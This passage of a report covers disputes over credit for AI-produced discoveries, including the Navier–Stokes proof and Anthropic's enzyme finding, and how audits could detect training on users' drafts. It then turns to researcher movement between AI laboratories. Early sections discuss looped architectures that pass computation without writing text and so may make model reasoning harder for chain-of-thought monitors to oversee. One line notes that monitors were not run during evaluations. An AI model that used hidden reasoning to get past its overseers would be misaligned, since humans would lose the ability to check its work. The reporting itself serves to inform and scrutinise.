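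Outsiders could investigate all three cases because the weights were public. They cannot inspect a closed model in this way.

### The "secret technique" in GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared about two days before OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026. The technique was recurrent depth. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* (2026), a blog post by a critic who builds software for auditing models, says the article's technical claims came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development.

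An ordinary language model passes each token once through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights, before it produces the next token. A model with recurrent depth passes the intermediate result through the same blocks again. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs through its 22 blocks twice. It does about as much computation per token as a model with 44 different blocks but stores only half as many weights for them. The model writes no text between the two passes, which is why the report alarmed people who monitor chains of thought.

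The critic traces the idea back ten years. In 2016 Graves, at DeepMind, published a method for a recurrent network to learn how many steps of computation to use on each input. Dehghani and colleagues, at Google, applied this to Transformers in 2018. In their design, a small trained function outputs a stopping probability after each pass, and the model stops once the sum of these probabilities crosses a threshold. Giannou and colleagues gave it the name "looped transformer" in 2023.

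In February 2025 Geiping and colleagues released a model of 3.5 billion weights with two opening blocks, four shared blocks that run in a loop, and two closing blocks. They varied the number of loops during training so that users can choose the number when they run the model. At 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 blocks, although the model stores only eight.

The academics came first, and OpenAI had access to their work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cited Geiping's paper in a joint statement in July 2025 as an example of a design that could make models harder to monitor. The critic is right that the method is old, but OpenAI had not claimed to have invented recurrent depth. The phrase "secret technique" came from journalists, who, according to flyingpenguin, also credited academic researchers with the idea.

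OpenAI may still have a secret about how to use the method in a very large model. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable, and that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary one. A frontier laboratory would have to repeat such tests at its own scale, and a competitor that learned the results would save money.

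How much money looping saves is uncertain. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, says that studies have found savings of 50 to 90 per cent in computing power, which would be a compute multiplier of two to ten. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that compared looped and ordinary models of approximately the same size, memory needs and computation per token. It estimated that looping saves 6.8 to 18 per cent of training computation, a multiplier of about 1.07 to 1.22. The *SMELT* estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of looping itself, because the models it compared differed in fewer other ways.

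OpenAI has not formally confirmed that Astra uses a looped architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that OpenAI could instead have doubled the number of ordinary blocks. Kahn comes closer to confirming it, reporting that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep Astra's reasoning legible. That is a journalist's paraphrase, and Pachocki promised further details later. flyingpenguin says that Pachocki also rejected the claim of novelty, but Pachocki does not mention novelty in the post that Raschka reproduces. He complains there about "confused reporting" that might start a race towards models nobody can monitor.

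If Astra does use the method, secrecy has also kept Geiping from being credited in the usual way, through a citation in a published description of the model. Academics whose methods are used in commercial models may learn of it only from a leak, which they cannot easily use to support a grant application.

### Earlier mathematics behind OpenAI's August results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results and attributed them to an internal Astra model. The company said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In two cases, mathematicians pointed to earlier papers that already contained much of the work.

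In one result, OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and reversed, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, the Cambridge mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio found that the construction combined a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun with a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. OpenAI cited both papers in its manuscript, but its announcement did not mention them and presented the field as having stood still. Only specialists who read the manuscript therefore saw Kun and Thom credited.

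Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made the other complaint, about a result on how densely spheres can be packed. Miller said the crucial argument came from his 2016 paper with Henry Cohn. OpenAI's manuscript cites that paper once, for a preliminary step. Miller called the pattern systematic and described it as research misconduct.

OpenAI's bibliography lists the earlier papers, so its access to them is not in doubt. The similarity is also specific, if Fournier-Facio and Miller are right. OpenAI could reply that combining Kun's and Thom's papers was a real advance, because nobody had done it in the seven years since 2019. It could also say that partial results do not count as progress "on the main result". Neither reply would justify citing a paper only for a minor step if the proof depends on that paper.

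An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI later changed the announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin, the company kept the original date and did not note the correction.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month later OpenAI announced a much bigger result, and this time the people who complained had not yet published their work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

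∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. Its official statement accepts a proof of any of four results. In versions A and B, motion without an outside force always stays smooth, and in versions C and D, a blow-up can occur under a smooth force.

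To prove C or D, a mathematician can choose a motion that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force it requires. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which makes the example useless. The hard part is designing a motion whose enormous terms nearly cancel, leaving a smooth force. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing blow-ups with less smooth forces for related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

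Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, took up their approach about a year before the dispute. He worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says this was a personal collaboration and that neither employer was officially involved. The dates below come mainly from Buckmaster's public statement and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

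- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. A week later they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step.
- **28 August:** OpenAI began training a new internal model, which did exceptionally well in mathematics.
- **1 September:** OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It set the new model to work on all the open ones.
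- **3 September:** Buckmaster, who knew of the rumours, emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge would publish soon. The mathematician asked for details so that they could avoid competing, and offered computing power.
- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents completed a proof of versions C and D, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Verification in Lean took another 17 hours.
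- **6 September:** Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and a colleague spoke to Buckmaster twice. They learned that he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and not, as OpenAI had believed, Navier–Stokes.
- **7 September:** Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results, in write-ups that Buckmaster considered too rough to publish. He made his complaint public hours before OpenAI's announcement.
- **8 September:** OpenAI published its proof, which is 166 pages long. Bubeck and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the company's conduct.
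- **10 September:** OpenAI updated its account of the data from Codex.
- **11 September:** Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI laboratories for putting speed before verification and attribution, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*.
- **October:** OpenAI gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation to help mathematicians examine results produced by AI. Realtid's *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics had accused the company of plagiarism.

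### What the two sides say about the calls

Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said that a model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue. During the calls he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried easier problems first and used an immense amount of computing power.

OpenAI's published account is closer to Buckmaster's version than to Bubeck's message. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the model's own solution to a version of the Euler problem, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups of agents. Bubeck may have been thinking only of mathematical input. He says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

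They also disagree about Alpöge. Buckmaster says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply that he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

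The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Buckmaster also describes a proposal that he alone should write up the Navier–Stokes result, so Alpöge was probably excluded from writing up OpenAI's proof, not from the pair's Euler paper. Whether excluding him was reasonable depends partly on how independent he was. Bubeck says he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models.

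When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster understood this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew the remark immediately, after Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. The Next Web could not verify either man's account of the private conversations.

### Applying the test to Navier–Stokes

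OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force, but its own Euler result uses no such force. Nobody else has claimed a finished proof for Navier–Stokes, although Buckmaster said he and Alpöge believed they had one for a version with weaker viscosity. He credits the basic idea of their programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI also admits that it had one piece of outside information, the rumour. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. A company can learn from a rumour that a problem is within reach of current models, even if it learns none of the mathematics. Willison (2026) compares this to computer security, where somebody who hears that a program has a flaw can set AI agents to find it. He estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the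 same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million, which few people would spend on a problem they thought hopeless.

Buckmaster says the pair put all their drafts into Codex, but it is unclear whether the drafts reached OpenAI's model that way. He asked OpenAI about this during the calls. "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer," he wrote, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

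According to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, OpenAI trains on conversations from individual Codex accounts unless the user switches this off. It does not train on data from business accounts by default. The Next Web lists the pair's products and plans among the facts that could still settle the dispute.

OpenAI's update of 10 September went further than its first statement. ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that the company had investigated the prompts Buckmaster entered into Codex during the previous two months and concluded that they could not have influenced the work in any way, including through training. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the project, when by Buckmaster's account progress was slow. The update does not cover Alpöge's prompts.

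Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had proved a blow-up with an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else trying that. OpenAI says it gave all four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, so some would have worked on C and D, the versions that allow an outside force, in any case. If its prompts confirm this, the choice of version is weak evidence of copying.

A shared method would be stronger evidence, but opinion on whether the methods match has moved in OpenAI's favour. Quanta Magazine reported in September that both teams had relied on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reports that Bubeck granted at a briefing that OpenAI's method was similar to the pair's, although OpenAI's written account says that the proofs "differ significantly". By mid-October several experts who had studied OpenAI's proof thought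 that it did not follow the Spanish approach. One of them, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that the resemblance might be superficial and that OpenAI might have published the proof before understanding it.

That would help OpenAI against the charge of copying, but it would also be embarrassing. If the company's own mathematicians misjudged how the proof worked, their early statements about its similarity to other work were unreliable as evidence for or against copying. The proof is also hard for outsiders to read. In September the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he doubted anybody had fully checked it, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). In mid-October mathematicians still disagreed about the proof and about whether the episode amounted to plagiarism, according to *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (The Irish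 Times, 2026).

Independent discovery is plausible. Two people working with language models had solved the Euler problem in mid-August. OpenAI then applied about 10,000 agents to the next step, using a new model that it calls significantly more capable than Astra. The evidence supports Buckmaster's claim that news of the pair's progress prompted OpenAI's effort, but it does not show that the pair's drafts shaped the proof. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

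### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic faced a similar complaint two weeks later. In late September 2026 it announced that AI agents had discovered enzymes with promise for biotechnology. The enzymes were reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five examples and told them to search gene sequence databases. The agents found candidates in jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, next to arrays of genes for RNA molecules. Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs and said that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

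Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for much of the work and had shown it drafts of a manuscript and of Mestre's dissertation. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article published in the Irish Times, says reporters reviewed messages, figures and other material that seemed to show Claude had been extensively involved. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had known about Mestre's systems for years.

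Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's first statement, but an outsider cannot check it. In 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on conversations unless users opted out, so an auditor would want to know which conversations it had used for the model in question.

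Mestre has good evidence that he was first, but weaker evidence of copying. He was struck that the agents had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment as his team and had drawn similar conclusions about the RNA genes. That coincidence would be much more remarkable if there were hundreds of suitable experiments than if there were two or three. He also doubted that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly, though computers are good at searching billions of sequences.

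Claude could also have learned of the enzymes Mestre had found from a public document instead of his chats. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent covering them in 2023, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The filing may not have described the RNA arrays, which Anthropic calls Claude's key contribution and which Mestre says his team had identified more than a year earlier. Mestre accepts that "coincidences happen" and that people in his field do similar things.

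### What an audit would have to check

Comparing two finished works cannot settle these cases, because a model could produce the same proof by reasoning or by recalling somebody's draft. Mossel (2026) made this point in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute. He notes that when a user asks a model where a result came from, the model may report that its search found nothing, and the user then declares the result new. Such a search could not have found Buckmaster's drafts or Mestre's manuscript, since neither was public.

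Mossel proposes that anyone who credits an AI with a discovery should publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and its weights, and the complete record of prompts and answers. Laboratories are unlikely to agree, since this would reveal most of their secrets. Publishing the data could also expose the private drafts that the complainants wanted to protect. A confidential auditor could avoid both problems but would need access to several kinds of records.

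- The auditor would first identify every account the researchers used and establish which settings applied to it and when. For Navier–Stokes, that means Alpöge's accounts as well as Buckmaster's, over the whole year.
- The auditor would then trace the conversations into the training data. Removing names and email addresses from a draft can leave the mathematics intact. A company might also use conversations to train a grading model or to write practice problems, so the search would have to include data derived from the drafts and the earlier models that helped to make the final one.
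- Access logs would show whether employees or agents had opened the drafts. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of parts of the internet, and the auditor would need to know what it contained. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents ran without live web access. But he also said that the company's monitors used to run only on released products and not during evaluations, so the lack of an alarm would prove little.
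- Dated prompts and messages, including those from failed attempts, would show when the successful method first appeared and whether a person had suggested it.

The auditor could also test the model itself. If it had been trained on the drafts, it might assign a higher probability to their exact wording than to similar passages that the researchers wrote but never uploaded. A negative result would not rule out training on the drafts, because a model can learn an idea without memorizing its wording.

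It would be more informative to train a version of the model without the drafts and see whether it still finds the proof, but that would be extremely expensive. Even one more run of the agents could cost $6.5 million on Willison's assumptions, and a single failure to find the proof might be bad luck.

An audit could more easily rule out copying than prove it. If neither the drafts nor anything derived from them had entered the training data, and no employee or agent had opened them, copying through the product would be practically impossible. If the drafts had entered the training data, the auditor would still have to work out whether they made any difference among trillions of other tokens. Laboratories confident of their records would therefore benefit from such an audit, and their secrecy currently prevents them from proving that they did not copy.

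Researchers have little legal protection. Audrey Im, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in November 2026, explains that copyright protects the wording of a paper but not its ideas, and that patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. A trade-secret claim could fail, as the one in Trinidad v. OpenAI did, because the researcher voluntarily typed the idea into a company's product. The company's terms may also permit it to use the idea. US regulators could act if a company misled users about how it uses their data, but someone would first have to discover this.

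A British legal commentary from Mondaq advises researchers to check what a tool may retain or learn from before they enter anything new, and to keep dated records of who made the important decisions. These records would help prove who was first, but would not show what happened inside the company. After Anthropic's announcement, Mestre began winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

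## Data on staff moving between laboratories

When researchers change employers, most update their LinkedIn page or announce the move on X. Data companies use this information to count how many people join and leave each laboratory. Job changes are therefore much easier to track than the reuse of ideas; Buckmaster and Mestre could not tell whether theirs had entered a company's models. The counts show how many people could have taken know-how to a rival, but not what they took.

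### Arrivals and departures

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Its main measure is the number of people who started these jobs in a given period divided by the number who left them.

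The figures in the last column of the table come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) describes these figures as the share of employees still at the company two years after joining.

| Company | Joiners per leaver | Period | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Two-year retention |
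|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – | 64% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% | 80% |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But its current figure covers a single quarter, which had not ended when Zeki compiled the data, while the others cover a whole year.

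A high ratio of hires to departures can also reflect fast hiring more than loyal staff. If two laboratories each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, but one hires 200 people and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20. Growth explains only part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, however. Departures as a share of starting staff equal the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. If both companies grew in 2025 at their average rates, departures were about 7 per cent of starting staff at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI.

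Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6 per cent of joiners did. DeepMind could still have gained specialists in these areas if enough more people joined than left. At two joiners per leaver, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners would include about 31.

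SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Such ratios can be high even when few people move. The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, lists the six companies Anthropic hires from most. Google is first, followed by Meta and the payments company Stripe, and OpenAI is not on the list.

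### What public profiles miss

Zeki's count excludes managers and executives, so it probably leaves out some of the people who know most. It also misses anyone without a public profile. Some people update their profiles late, and a researcher on garden leave may keep listing the old employer for months. Part of the fall in DeepMind's ratio in 2026 may therefore reflect decisions people made in 2025.

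Academic studies usually identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords, which can miss researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies call many of their researchers "member of technical staff", which contains no such keyword, so a researcher who lists only that title is not counted as an AI worker. Zeki does include the title. LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately, so SignalFire (2026) left the division out of its comparison of laboratories. The 64 per cent in the table covers Meta as a whole.

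### Some moves of 2026

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, announced on 17 June that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) reports that he had co-led Gemini's development since 2024 and that many credit him with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT. Two days later, John Jumper said he would leave DeepMind for Anthropic, according to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026). Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Two colleagues from the AlphaFold project soon followed him.

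The two moves probably differ in how much secret knowledge a rival could gain. DeepMind published AlphaFold's methods, and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that outside researchers were already continuing the work. Google has published much less about how it trains Gemini, so Shazeer knows more that OpenAI could not have learned from publications.

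Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and then lost several of its founders. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late that year. In January 2026, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Lilian Weng left that summer and was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She cited her health, and The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI.

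Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures were mainly about money. The researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI could have gained from the hires even without learning any new methods from them.

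Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, an automatically compiled list of about 50 moves reported in the press, lists Zoph as moving on to DeepMind in August and Metz to Meta. If that is right, Zoph worked for three competing laboratories within eight months. The list is not very reliable, but how short it is shows that news reports cover only a tiny fraction of the people Zeki tracks.

Chinese companies also recruit from American laboratories. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at DeepMind who had worked on Gemini, took over the research division of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in February 2025. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025 and now runs its work on foundation models, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. A company that hires such researchers can improve quickly without distilling other companies' models, which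 makes it harder to attribute Chinese progress to copied outputs.

### Meta's pay offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often approached them himself. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers of around that size. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues that summer, denied that the three of them had received $100 million bonuses.

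Press reports gave higher figures. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reported packages of $200 million to $500 million, and Kahn and Goldman mention reports of offers in the billions. These figures come mostly from unnamed sources. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. His statement is good evidence that Meta made very large offers, but it does not establish their size.

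Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then came to run Meta's new laboratory. The investment was not pay, but its size is better documented than the pay figures.

Headline pay figures can also mislead because much of the pay is stock that employees receive over several years. Someone who leaves after one year of a $200 million package spread evenly over four years may collect only $50 million. Axios reported that several of Meta's recruits left quickly, some of them for OpenAI.

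A company may make such an offer to gain a researcher's skill or her knowledge of a rival's secrets, to attract other researchers, or to harm the company she leaves. The size of the offer does not distinguish between these motives.

### Hiring a team by licensing its technology

Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and a team of his researchers from Character.AI, the start-up he had founded after leaving. Noqta's *Noam Shazeer, Transformer Co-Inventor and Gemini Lead, Joins OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a licensing deal. In such deals, the larger company pays to use the start-up's technology and hires its founders and key researchers, while the start-up continues to exist and the payment compensates its investors. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff this way in 2024 for a reported $650 million, and Google hired leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf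 in 2025 for a reported $2.4 billion.

The licence removes much of the legal risk of hiring a whole team, because the start-up has agreed that the buyer may use what its former employees know. A buyer may also hope to avoid a merger review, since it does not acquire the company. Britain's competition authority nevertheless decided in 2024 that it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

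A licensing deal does not stop the people hired through it from leaving again. Shazeer left Google less than two years after the deal, and Google's payment gave it no right to stop him taking the knowledge he had gained there with him.

Hiring a team from another company can also lead existing staff to leave. John Langford, who led Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, resigned in November 2026 after Microsoft moved the group into its AI division. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* quotes his complaint that the philosophy of the "ex-Inflection leadership" was "scaling, and aggressively not research". This is Langford's account, and Microsoft had not responded publicly.

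### Non-compete clauses and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. DeepMind has used such clauses in Britain, some lasting six months. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign somebody who couldn't start until then.

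Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about their contracts. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had an interest in weakening those contracts. Google replied that its contracts followed market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it is reasonable, which depends largely on whether it goes further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Because AI methods become outdated quickly, a short ban protects a lot, while the final months of a long ban may protect little and still harm the researcher's career. If a method loses half its value every four months, it loses seven-eighths of its original value during a 12-month ban, but only one-eighth in the last four months.

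California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, when it adopted a law that voids contracts restraining anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2023 it extended the ban to agreements signed elsewhere. TechRepublic reports that some of DeepMind's British researchers were considering a move to California for this reason.

### What mobility does to innovation

In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's 1872 law against non-competes had helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with their employers, while Californian engineers moved freely and spread know-how among many firms. Each firm would have liked to bind its own staff, but all of them gained from being able to hire from one another. Gilson regarded the law as a historical accident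 because it was passed long before the computer industry existed.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in 2006 with US survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the sample average. Job changing was also common in the computer industry elsewhere in California, which points to state law as a cause. It was not as common in other Californian industries, which suggests that the law alone is not enough. Other differences between the places compared could also explain the results.

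Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, which allowed a better test. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors in Michigan before and after the change, and compared them with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to those states.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied whether less mobility reduces innovation by comparing patents before and after many changes in state law on noncompete agreements. An average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years. This is strong evidence that free movement helps innovation, although part of the fall could be a switch to secrecy, because a firm whose staff cannot leave has less need of patents. Frontier laboratories already keep many of their best methods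 secret, so patent counts cannot show whether they would invent more or fewer such methods under a different law.

The opposing argument is that a company will invest less in research if competitors can get the results by hiring its staff. Jessica Jeffers found some support for this, also using changes in state law. When non-competes became easier to enforce, established firms that relied on skilled staff invested more in physical capital. But fewer employees left to start companies, so existing firms benefited partly at the expense of new ones.

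Wang and colleagues studied AI workers directly, using 460 million job records to trace hiring by 3,502 listed American companies between 2010 and 2023. For each company they calculated an "AI pool", which is the average share of staff working on AI at the firms its AI hires came from, weighted by the number hired from each. If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 2 per cent of staff work on AI, and one from a firm where 0.4 per cent do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.6 per cent.

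Wang and colleagues then estimated how sales varied with the AI pool among companies with similar capital, materials and labour. The coefficient was about 0.005, so doubling the pool was associated with roughly 0.35 per cent higher sales. Earlier studies found a contribution four to six times larger for ordinary IT workers, but there are about ten times as many of them. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the AI effect two to three times as large relative to the size of the workforce.

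Better companies may hire from better places. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by using differences between states in non-compete enforcement, which affects whom a company can hire. The effect remained positive, but they did not rely on its exact size.

Their finding that companies gain most by hiring from "flat" organisations is less convincing, because their measure of flatness may mostly identify large employers. They divide the number of employees by the number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20.

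Free movement could also concentrate talent in a few companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, analysed moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. The top tenth of companies received 55.8 per cent of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. But in an average year, about 27 per cent of the American companies at the centre of the network of AI workers' moves lost that position, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the network for other workers.

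Li and colleagues also found that companies whose position in the network improved sharply were later worth about 10 per cent more than similar companies. The same good prospects may have attracted both investors and researchers, so the finding does not prove that the new staff brought valuable knowledge. The study ends in 2022 because the data on job changes become less complete after that, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed.

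On balance, the evidence favours mobility. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where they cannot use non-competes, and they have still invested enormous sums, so the risk of losing staff has not removed their incentive to invest. But that risk may have changed how they protect their results. A laboratory that cannot keep its researchers may tell each of them less, which would slow its work. These studies also count the faster spread of knowledge as a benefit, but if a smaller lead makes the leading laboratory less careful, reduced safety could offset part of that benefit.

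### Safety researchers

Zeki's published breakdown covers specialisms such as language models, computer vision and robotics, but includes no figure for safety. Claims about how staff moves affect safety work therefore rest mostly on reasoning and individual cases.

Safety researchers can spread good practice when they change employers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very capable future systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic to do similar work. Whether his move made AI safer overall depends on which company needed him more and whether OpenAI replaced him. Safety teams are small, so a few departures can matter even when a laboratory's total headcount is growing fast. Axios notes that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for long periods, and that frequent departures interrupt projects.

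Garden leave delays the spread of safety methods as well as other knowledge. An employer could shorten it for people who work only on safety, but many of them also know how the models work. *Pathways to AGI*, a study of the people behind large language models, describes the network these people form as small and dense, with OpenAI at its centre.

 

In such a network, a laboratory has reason to worry that any conversation about a model's design will reach a competitor. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also treats the movement of key people as a form of knowledge transfer, not just staff turnover.

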